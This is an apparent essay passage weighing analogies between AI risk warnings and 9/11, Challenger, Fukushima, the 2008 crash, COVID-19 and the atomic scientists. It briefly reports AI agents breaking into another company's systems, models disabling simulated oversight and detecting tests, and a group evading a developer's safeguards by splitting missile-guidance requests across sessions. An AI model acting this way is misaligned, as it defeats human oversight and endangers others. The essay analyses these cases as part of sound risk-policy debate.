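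People also compared dangers other than AI with 2001. When Crawford spoke in May of a "blinking red situation", he listed quantum computing, cyber warfare and drones as well as AI, according to IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is 'fraying'*. In the review, the House Intelligence Committee called the country's defences against foreign spies "eerily similar" to its defences against terrorists before the attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the members that the warning lights were blinking red over Chinese hacking, Russian sabotage and Iran's proxies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* (2026), by Hoffman and Farah Pandith, is about drones and online radicalisation. The Cipher Brief article described the use of nuclear weapons as a likelier shock than terrorism,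 a cyberattack or another pandemic.

Any of these warnings may be right, but a president who responded to every comparison with 2001 would have no priorities left. The comparison doesn't help him decide which danger to address first, because a story about neglected warnings fits all of them about equally well.

### Did officials imagine too much?

Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated fears of cyberattack, thinks that the people warning about AI have learned the wrong lesson from 2001. He argues that officials suffered from "over active imaginations". After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American security establishment looked for new threats and became preoccupied with exotic ones, such as chemical and biological terrorism and attacks through computer networks. Officials imagined too many to know which to concentrate on, and the attack that came was by 19 men with knives who hijacked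 four airliners. Bobbitt's two dangers, a cyberattack and a biological attack, are the same ones that preoccupied officials at the turn of the century. Lawson concludes that talk of AI doom is a dangerous distraction, as the earlier talk was.

He saw some of this himself. In the summer of 1999, as an intern at a research centre in Monterey, California, he wrote up incidents of chemical and biological terrorism for a database. They included most of those involving Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to make and spread anthrax, but failed because turning a biological agent into a working weapon is extremely difficult. In 2001, as a student in Washington, he studied the hacking that accompanied the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians and found that it fell well short of being the first war in cyberspace,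 as it had been described. By then experts had been predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor" for ten years.

The record supports him. The agencies regularly applied their method for avoiding surprise attacks to only one part of the al-Qaeda threat, the group's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The president's brief of 28 August 2001 mentioned chemical attacks but not hijacked aircraft.

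It is much harder to show that the worry about exotic weapons caused the failure. There is no sign, for instance, that the man at FBI headquarters who held up the Minneapolis request was distracted by work on anthrax. Officials had also imagined something close to the simple attack, as the 1998 brief and Richard Clarke's exercise show, but nobody did the dull work that should have followed. "Failure of imagination" and "over active imaginations" are therefore both poor descriptions. Lawson is still right that attention is limited, and that hours spent on one danger are not available for another.

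A better reply is that the technology has changed. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts much of Lawson's history, including that officials exaggerated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and that for two decades terrorists produced only crude weapons that killed few people. But it argues that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not.

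The disagreement therefore depends on why groups like Aum Shinrikyo failed. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. If it lacked knowledge that an AI model could have supplied, its failure is weak evidence about what the next group could do. If it failed at the hands-on laboratory work, a model that answers questions may not have helped enough, and Lawson's history is still a good guide. One relevant case is from the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory for biological defence. So an exotic attack came within weeks of the simple one, apparently from a person who already had the skill and the materials.

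The Homeland Security News Wire article and Lidovky.cz also argue that the present fears don't feel like hype because the heads of AI companies, not politicians, are raising the alarm. This argument is weak because experts as well as politicians were worried about cyberattacks in the 1990s, and company heads may gain when people think their products are powerful.

Lawson's history is also much less relevant to loss of control. He accuses Easterly of having "laundered" the AI industry's story about "rogue agents". But OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, have published their own findings, as the Mexican columnist Rodrigo Pacheco notes in *A 25 años del 11S nuevos riesgos y fragilidades* (2026). Failed predictions about terrorists cannot show that the break-in was only a story.

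### Neustadt and May's method

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May designed a way of checking comparisons like these. They taught it to officials at Harvard and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They had found that leaders under pressure tend to seize on a past event that seems to match the present one. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, for example, President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria in the 1930s.

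Neustadt and May recommend that officials start with the present, writing down in separate lists what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, before listing how the present resembles the past event and how it differs. They add a question that Russell Alexander, a public health doctor, asked in 1976 when he was advising the US government on a feared influenza epidemic: what new information would make you change your mind?

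At the end of 2026, brief lists for AI might look like this:

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks. Some terrorists have long wanted biological weapons. | AI agents have broken into another company's systems during a test. Some models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. |
| Unclear | How much AI helps a novice with the practical work of making a pathogen | Whether such behaviour would grow into something that nobody could stop |
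| Presumed | Someone who wants to kill on a large scale will get a capable model before defences improve. | Much more capable systems will have similar tendencies, and companies will build them anyway. |

An official who made such lists in August 2001 would have put bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States under "known", and the date, place and method under "unclear". The trouble came from people presuming, almost without noticing, that an attack would be abroad if a report gave no location, and that hijackers would want to bargain for prisoners. Writing these presumptions down would have taken almost no effort, and someone might then have asked what evidence supported them.

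People who feel reassured about AI make presumptions too, for example that novices will fail at laboratory work, or that someone will always catch a misbehaving system in time, as Hugging Face did. Alexander's question makes these presumptions testable. If a controlled trial found that novices with AI completed the laboratory steps far more often than novices without it, sceptics about biological misuse should change their minds. Anyone confident that misbehaving systems will be caught should reconsider if an incident goes unnoticed for months.

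People who are alarmed about AI should also say what evidence would make them worry less. Several years in which AI systems became much more capable and broke their instructions less often would be a fair reason. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good test results might be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### Likenesses and differences

The soundest evidence in the August memo was that Bin Laden had said he wanted to attack Americans and had already attacked them. Misuse of AI also involves human enemies, but no single one stands out. *25 Years After 9/11*, Seth Jones's (2026) testimony at the July hearing, described formal groups, loose networks and lone actors, with no clear main threat like al-Qaeda.

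Some hostile groups already use AI for serious military work. Pacheco recounts Anthropic's report on a cell in northern Yemen that used one of its products to develop guidance and navigation software for three types of missile, one with a range of 2,000 kilometres. The members divided the work among separate sessions so that no single request looked like missile development. They test-flew a rocket, then returned to the product hours later to work out why it had failed. Loss of control over AI differs from both this case and bin Laden's because it may need no enemy, so nobody can judge its likelihood from declared aims and earlier attacks.

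The memo gave no date or target, but other parts of the government had the names of two of the hijackers, one of whom was listed in a telephone book. AI companies sometimes have similarly specific information about misuse, because they can see which account made each request. Lidovky.cz reports that Anthropic stopped some users of its models from doing research that could have been leading towards a biological weapon. Warnings about loss of control are specific in another way, because researchers can name a model, repeat a test and count how often the model breaks the rules, which no analyst could do with al-Qaeda. But they can't name the future system that would be dangerous, or the year.

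The two situations differ most plainly in secrecy. Almost everything about the threat was secret in the summer of 2001, whereas Pacheco says that today the dots are very visible and the warnings loud. If he is right, governments have only part of the problem that Easterly's council would solve. They already know about the main public incidents but lack agreement about what to do. Assembling more signals will not necessarily close this warning–response gap.

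Most of the signals that governments still lack are inside AI companies, which see their own incidents first and have unreleased models. The comparison with 2001 is most useful here. The CIA knew about Mihdhar's American visa for more than a year and a half before anyone connected the information, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents. Speaking of who now holds the keys, Cilluffo told the committee that "it's not going to be in government alone", Defense One reported. But AI companies sell the systems they would be reporting on, whereas the CIA and the FBI had no stake in al-Qaeda's success. A government that wants the companies' records needs either their consent or a law.

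Bush had five weeks to act after the memo, but no one knows how long governments have to act on AI. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI systems improving themselves could lead to human extermination before 2030. Governments probably have longer to make policy than Bush had, but they may get much less warning of any particular attack. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who helped to lead the committee's review, said that the 2001 attacks took years of planning, training camps and dozens of people, and that AI is "collapsing all of that" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings*, 2026).

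Gottheimer made this point while comparing AI with 2001, but it is an important difference between the two. Large plots leak, and according to Hindustan Times, analysts wrote in the president's brief of 12 September 2001 that the plot had been "widely known" in extremist circles. The Cipher Brief article similarly argues that a chemical or biological attack is so complex that security services should notice the preparations. If AI lets one person do the work of a dozen, there will be fewer messages to intercept and fewer people who might inform. Better intelligence sharing, the main reform after 2001, would then help less, and making the attack itself difficult would matter more.

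A proper search for Mihdhar would have required little more than some agents' time, and Easterly's council would need only slightly more resources. Other proposals would require far more, and people who accept the danger can still disagree about whether they are worth it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, expects a "next 9/11, enabled by AI", along with a financial crisis and perhaps a world war. Even so, he calls it nonrational to slow the improvement of AI models, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September.

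Governments can also do great harm by acting on a warning. American leaders went to war in Iraq in 2003 partly because they feared that Saddam Hussein might give al-Qaeda weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members died in the invasion and the civil war that followed, according to Homeland Security News Wire. This war is as much a part of the lesson of 2001 as the Phoenix memo is. Easterly's plan carries a similar risk, because officials who ask every week for the most dangerous plausible story will always get one. She would also have them record the evidence against each story, but that safeguard depends heavily on whether they do it honestly.

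The last and perhaps largest difference is that most of the remedies were already available in 2001, from the watchlist to new instructions for flight crews. The remedies for AI misuse are only partial. Organisations can update their software faster, AI developers can block dangerous requests, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for. These measures have limits. The cell in Yemen got round Anthropic's safeguards simply by splitting up its requests. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that there was no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems. An official who fully believed a warning about loss of control could order tests, research or slower development, but none of these is as dependable as a locked cockpit door is against hijackers.

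### Which claims survive

A warning about AI misuse or loss of control isn't wrong just because people ignore it. But this point matters less in 2026 than the people who make it suggest, because intelligence chiefs, a congressional committee and the United Nations have all repeated warnings about AI. Some of those who haven't acted have heard the warnings and disagree with them.

The argument that the danger from AI is likely to be real because it resembles the one in 2001 is weak for misuse and fails for loss of control. Misuse does resemble 2001 in that some people want to kill on a large scale and will use a method that defenders have neglected. But the chance of an AI-aided biological attack depends on how hard the laboratory work is and how well the safeguards hold, and the Phoenix and Minneapolis warnings provide almost no information about either. Loss of control would involve a machine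 pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend, and nothing in al-Qaeda's attack, which people planned, corresponds to that. The evidence has to come from tests and incidents, and some of it is worrying regardless of what happened in 2001.

The 2001 case supports some modest measures against the misuse of AI, but chip controls and slower development have to be justified on other grounds. Governments could combine reports from companies and agencies, make a named official responsible for following them up, and list in advance the signs that would reveal an attack. The House Intelligence Committee recalls the 9/11 Commission's advice to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and a weekly council would be one way to do that.

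Only the lesson about reporting applies to loss of control over AI. A government should hear quickly when a company loses track of its AI agents, but it would also need engineers who can judge whether a system is safe to run, expertise it did not need against al-Qaeda. Easterly's essay also describes a closer parallel. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals. No enemy was involved, and the people who best understood the danger worked for a company that had helped build the shuttle.

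## Warnings before Challenger, Fukushima, the 2008 crash and COVID-19

People who cite 2001 in this argument often cite other disasters too. Jen Easterly's examples in an Oman Observer essay include the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the columnist Thomas Friedman cites COVID-19. No enemy planned any of these disasters, but they differ greatly in how well people understood the danger and in how much they would have had to give up to act on it.

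### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with the engineer Roger Boisjoly, compare each booster to a stack of coffee cups with the bottoms cut out. Two rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second.

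Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had reason to think that cold rings would seal too slowly. After a launch in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), Boisjoly found that the grease between the two rings had turned black because hot gas had got past the first ring. His colleague Arnie Thompson then squeezed a ring between two plates and drew the plates slightly apart. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F.

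On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for an overnight low of 18°F, and the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters were expected to be at 29°F by nine the next morning. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers had less than an hour to prepare charts for an evening teleconference with NASA. They recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

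The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident heard testimony about what happened next. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might then be unable to fly until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then decided to recommend the launch.

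Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready. Lund later said he had changed his mind because that evening he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that one would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight. The two most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the argument. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

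NASA would have lost very little by waiting. It had called off a launch attempt that day because of wind, and delays were routine. But a delay of a few hours would not have been enough, because Thiokol expected the O-rings to reach only 38°F by two in the afternoon.

### Adding the flights without damage

The engineers' critics replied, plausibly, that gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F in October 1985. According to the Presidential Commission, managers compared the temperatures only of flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no clear trend. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley describe the plotted points as U-shaped in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. People left out the undamaged flights because they thought these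 contained no information about the effect of temperature.

Including them changes the picture completely:

| Temperature of the rings at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

All the undamaged flights were warm. If damage had struck seven of the 24 flights at random, regardless of temperature, the four coldest would all have been damaged only about once in 300 times. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cold and warm flights was chosen after seeing the results. But the engineers already had a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold.

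Damage to a ring did not usually destroy a shuttle, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at the forecast launch temperature of 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. These figures are uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch, so the statisticians had to extrapolate a long way. Taken at face value, they imply that waiting until it was 60°F would have saved about 0.8 lives on average (11% of a crew of seven) and reduced the risk of losing a very expensive spacecraft. NASA distrusted calculations of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything".

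Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that a single graph of damage against temperature for every flight would have stopped the launch, and that none of their 13 charts contained one. Their case rested mainly on one cold flight, so the warm flight in October badly undermined it. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

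Robison and colleagues answer that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures for earlier flights but did not have most of them. They also think Tufte measured the wrong thing, because he counted damage of all kinds while the engineers feared that the rings would not seal at all. The best evidence for that was the grease, which was black over as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference after the cold flight but light grey over 30 to 40 degrees after the warm one.

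Boisjoly was defending himself in that paper, but it is convincing about what he and his colleagues knew. Even so, the case they presented was weak. Boisjoly's own list of the charts includes temperatures for only two past flights, along with four ground tests at 47°F to 52°F in which no gas got past the rings. (The list also makes it doubtful that anyone saw the famous U-shaped graph that night.) But the engineers did establish that NASA was about to fly far outside its experience, and under NASA's usual practice that should have been enough to stop the launch.

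Anyone who cites Challenger in an argument about AI should avoid repeating the managers' mistake of looking only at the flights with damage. A list of incidents in which AI agents broke their instructions can't show whether the problem gets worse as models improve unless it also includes the number of uneventful runs and how capable each model was.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains how NASA's own documents changed her mind. She concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, and called the process behind it the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines this as departures from a norm, such as a safety standard, becoming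 ingrained in an organisation.

Engineers and managers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings one flight at a time. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, found reasons to think the rings would still hold, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle flew again and came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. The designers had expected no erosion of the rings, but at one stage managers were accepting a predicted worst case of 90 thousandths of an inch, believing that a ring would seal with up to 95.

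Vaughan and the Commission interpreted some of the same events very differently. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission saw this as ignoring a rule. Vaughan found that managers issued waivers as signed documents after an extra review, so Mulloy had followed the rules. She also noticed that the Commission called only seven of the 15 working engineers from the teleconference to testify, and that all seven had opposed the launch.

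Boisjoly disliked her account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because some people at Thiokol did resist. Robert Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping the rockets until it had fixed the seals. In December, Thiokol nevertheless asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system while engineers were still working on it. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, told the Presidential Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

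The normalization of deviance is probably the most useful idea people working on AI can take from these four disasters, because it explains how competent people who follow the rules can make a terrible decision. An AI developer might see a model evade oversight in a test, train it to do so less often, release it without harm, and then tolerate slightly more evasion from the next model. Outsiders could check the developer's records to see whether its limits had loosened over time.

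Finding the pattern would not prove that a disaster was coming. The boosters' O-rings are famous because they failed, but more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same danger category as the boosters, and charts for other components also contained the words "acceptable risk".

### Fukushima's trial calculation

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a 14-metre tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Its operator had prepared for a wave of up to 5.7 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. Seawater knocked out the emergency power, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

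Japanese government seismologists concluded in 2002 that an earthquake like the one that devastated a more northerly coast in 1896 could happen anywhere along the same ocean trench. In 2008, Fukushima's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could produce a wave of 8.4 to 15.7 metres, as Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported.

After the accident, TEPCO called its 2008 tsunami prediction a trial analysis that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* explains that no such tsunami had happened off Fukushima before. That was a reason to doubt the prediction, but the lower estimate that TEPCO preferred was more doubtful. It seems to have come from studies of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, although the coast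 had a record of earthquakes up to 8.6. Specialists quoted in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* found errors in the calculation that almost no experienced tsunami engineer would have made. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the accident could have been prevented if TEPCO and the regulator had followed international practice.

TEPCO's staff expected a sea wall to cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years, so a wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready for the 2011 tsunami. An executive asked for further study instead. But shareholders who later sued argued that the company could have put emergency power on higher ground, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). Down the coast at Tokai, another operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps at fairly low cost after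 the local government revised its tsunami estimate. Enough of the pumps kept working in 2011 to cool the reactor.

By delaying at Fukushima, TEPCO took a risk that would usually have ended without a disaster. A Greenpeace report, *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)*, cites a TEPCO team's 2007 estimate of about a 10% chance of a wave of six metres or more in 50 years. That is roughly 0.2% a year, or less than 1% between the 2008 calculation and the disaster, so a manager who put off the expense could expect to retire before such a wave came.

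The regulator did little to change this. The Greenpeace report also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that Japan's 2006 guidelines contained no concrete criteria for reassessing tsunami risk. TEPCO had voluntarily carried out the only reassessment in 2002, and the regulator never reviewed it. A parliamentary inquiry found that the company heavily influenced the agencies meant to supervise it, according to the International House of Japan (2026).

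Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the warning was good enough to act on. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports. The judges thought the data had given the executives no sense of urgency, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, replied that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, since earthquakes still cannot be predicted. The Supreme Court had already found two former executives not guilty of manslaughter in March 2025, as the campaign group CNIC's *News Watch* records.

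People who cite Fukushima as a clear example of an ignored warning should mention these rulings. Fukushima is a much stronger argument for outside review, because TEPCO made the alarming estimate, judged how seriously to take it, and would have had to pay for acting on it. An AI company that tests its own models before release is in the same position, whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

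### Rajan's warning about bankers' pay

In August 2005 central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to honour Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as head of the US Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). His research led him to conclude that new financial products had made the world riskier, though he had expected to find that they made it safer by spreading risk.

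His explanation was largely about pay. Fund managers earn more if they beat their rivals, and they can do so by taking a risk that brings a small profit in most years but occasionally a huge loss. Suppose an investment earns an extra 1% in a normal year but has a 2% chance each year of losing 60%. It loses money on average, yet about four in five managers who hold it for ten years will avoid a loss and look skilful. Managers also tend to copy one another, because losing money when everyone else does is unlikely to do their careers much harm.

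Rajan added that banks still held some of the risk on the loans they sold. If losses came and nobody knew which banks had them, the banks might stop lending to each other. He saw "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". Lending between banks did seize up in 2007 and 2008, although his main subject had not been American mortgages, where the losses began.

The audience was mostly hostile. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise slightly Luddite and "largely misguided". Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve defended Greenspan's approach and the new products. They had some evidence, because the banks had come through the stock market crash of 2000 to 2002 in good shape. Rajan explained how a crisis could happen but didn't predict when. Many economists who expected a crisis at the time were worried instead about a collapse of the dollar,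 which never came.

One of Rajan's remedies was to make managers keep some of their own money in what they managed, long enough to share any later losses. This would have cost the public almost nothing but the managers a good deal. Stricter limits on borrowing would have meant fewer loans and lower profits. A bank had little reason to hold back alone. Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said in July 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing. He resigned that November after enormous losses.

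AI companies face similar incentives if they gain from every early release while the harm they risk is rare and falls mostly on other people. Rajan's argument is then a good reason to expect them to take too much risk, and to think that only a rule binding all of them would change this. But the argument doesn't show how large the risk is, because fierce competition may also lead a business to cut corners when the worst result is usually minor, such as a bakery selling bad bread.

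### COVID-19 and the boy who cried wolf

Between January and August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists returned from China with a new strain of influenza, doctors found the first American case in Chicago, and the virus made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Officials from 12 states and many federal agencies took part. The draft report that October described confusion about which department was in charge, too little money, and too little domestic capacity to make masks and other equipment. The government had never properly refilled its stockpile of masks after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

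The coronavirus appeared in Wuhan about two months later. On 31 January 2020 President Trump barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. But the test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent to laboratories in early February were faulty, and federal rules largely prevented other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. For most of that month, officials could not tell how far the virus had spread.

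On 7 February Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu. Three days later he said publicly that it might "miraculously" go away by April. When Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned on 25 February that disruption to daily life might be severe, share prices fell and Trump was furious. He did not ask Americans to stay at home where possible until 16 March.

More masks and working tests would have cost little compared with what followed, though voters seldom reward stockpiling. Closing schools and businesses in February would have been far harder to justify, with only a few dozen known cases in the country. But epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay makes the outbreak about 25 times larger.

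Friedman drew on this history in a column in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He wrote that COVID-19 and the attacks of 2001 were both failures of imagination. AI worried him because criminals and terrorists could get hold of it and because it was "beginning to manifest a will of its own". He accused the AI companies of hiding how little they understood their own models. He cried "wolf" four times in the column, saying he would rather be remembered for a false alarm than fall victim to a real danger.

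His diagnosis of COVID-19 is mostly wrong. He concedes that experts had prepared in theory, but this understates the Crimson Contagion exercise, in which officials imagined a pandemic from China in detail and listed what would go wrong. They needed money, equipment and someone in charge, and more imagination would not have supplied them.

The fable also supports Friedman's argument less than he suggests. In Aesop's version a wolf does come, and it eats the sheep because the villagers have stopped listening. Friedman considers only the embarrassment of a false alarm, but false alarms also make people less likely to heed later warnings, and acting on them can be expensive.

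How much this matters depends on which of his remedies a government adopts. He says he will stop crying wolf when the United States and China start defending water systems, power grids and the internet together. That would be worth doing even if AI agents never ran out of control, because people already attack these systems. He also wants to slow AI development until its makers are sure they can control it. COVID-19 is a good argument for stockpiling masks but a much weaker one for this open-ended slowdown, which would delay the new drugs and materials he expects from AI.

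Friedman quotes Eric Beinhocker of Oxford, who wants AI companies to be liable for harm their agents do. The aftermath of Fukushima suggests that such liability can compensate some victims but do little to deter future executives. Japanese courts made TEPCO pay damages to evacuees but ultimately cleared its executives of personal liability.

Trump's reported fear of a market crash is a closer parallel to February 2020, when he also feared a falling market. Friedman writes that, according to his colleagues' sources, the president dismisses fears of extinction from AI as a "hoax" because he worries that a slowdown in AI would crash the market. If so, he may again be slow to respond to bad news. But his motive is not evidence about AI, just as it was not evidence about the virus in 2020.

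Beinhocker also says that the latest models can improve, copy and preserve themselves, and that they evolve at computer speed. If that led to harm that multiplied like an infection, waiting for visible damage would be as bad a mistake as it was in 2020. But by February 2020 epidemiologists had estimates of how fast the coronavirus was spreading between people, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI systems escaping control.

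### Understanding the danger, and being able to wait

Thiokol's engineers knew why cold was dangerous, but not at what temperature it became so. At Fukushima, people already understood that seawater would ruin electrical equipment, but they disagreed about whether a wave large enough to reach it would ever arrive. Epidemiologists understood in outline how a new respiratory virus would spread. Rajan had the least knowledge to draw on. He explained why bankers would take hidden risks, but could not say where the losses would start or how bad they would be.

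His position is the closest to that of people who warn about loss of control over AI. They can explain how training might produce a system with the wrong goal, and they have small examples from experiments, but they don't know how capable such a system would have to be before nobody could stop it. The dispute over the use of AI in biological attacks is more like the one at Fukushima. Both sides agree that a pathogen could kill millions, but they disagree about whether AI will make an attack by unskilled people likely.

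Only NASA could have reduced the danger just by waiting. The weather would have warmed up, and Challenger could have flown in conditions that engineers had already tried. Waiting would not have helped TEPCO unless it also moved its generators or shut down the plant. A bank that stopped lending in 2006 would have lost business to its rivals, and if all the banks had stopped suddenly, they might have started the crisis themselves. Waiting was the mistake in the response to COVID-19 in February 2020.

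A general pause in AI development is very different from a delayed launch. It would make the next models safer only if researchers used the time to find better tests and safeguards, and some of that work may require the more capable models that a pause would prevent. Companies that kept going would also gain on those that stopped. Challenger is a much better guide to the release of a single model. When a company's own engineers cannot explain a worrying test result, the company can usually delay the release for a few weeks while they investigate, and it should not require them to prove that the model will cause a disaster.

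## The atomic scientists' warnings as a model for AI researchers

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, and the physicists who made the first atomic bombs are the usual precedent for their position. Between 1934 and 1946, some of these physicists tried to keep their discoveries secret and urged governments to build a bomb before Germany did. They also argued against dropping one on a city without first demonstrating it and campaigned for an international body to control the technology, but governments acted most readily on the advice to build.

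### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could make a nucleus release two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the energy would multiply very fast. According to the historian Spencer Weart, Szilárd was the only person concentrating on the problem for over five years. He had the right mechanism but knew of no element that would work, because nobody discovered until the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split.

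Katja Grace studied Leó Szilárd's career for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it less dangerous. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently vetted them. Szilárd's forecasts were good. He foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and the importance such weapons might have in the conflict with Germany. But his secret 1934 patent achieved little. It isn't clear whether he meant it to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither.

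After the discovery of fission, Szilárd asked other physicists to stop publishing their results. Enrico Fermi thought a weapon unlikely and disliked censorship. Szilárd later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. People disagree about AI today in almost the same terms.

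In March 1939 Fermi agreed to follow the majority, who wanted secrecy, but within days the group learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris was publishing anyway. Joliot-Curie also declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Grace concluded that this paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

Szilárd had more success once the war began, when he led an effort to withhold American results, as the Nuclear Museum records. Grace thinks his work on secrecy probably slowed the German project, though Germany would have ended up far behind for other reasons. The voluntary agreement in 1939 failed because a single laboratory refused to join, which is a lesson for AI companies that hope to slow down by the same means.

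### A warning that officials heeded

Szilárd feared that German scientists were working on a bomb, and he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin D. Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. They told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, and asked the government to move faster by keeping in regular contact with the physicists, securing a supply of uranium and speeding up experiments.

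Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which provided $6,000 for materials. *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, in Physics World, credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Grace, however, found that the letter alerted Roosevelt, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work.

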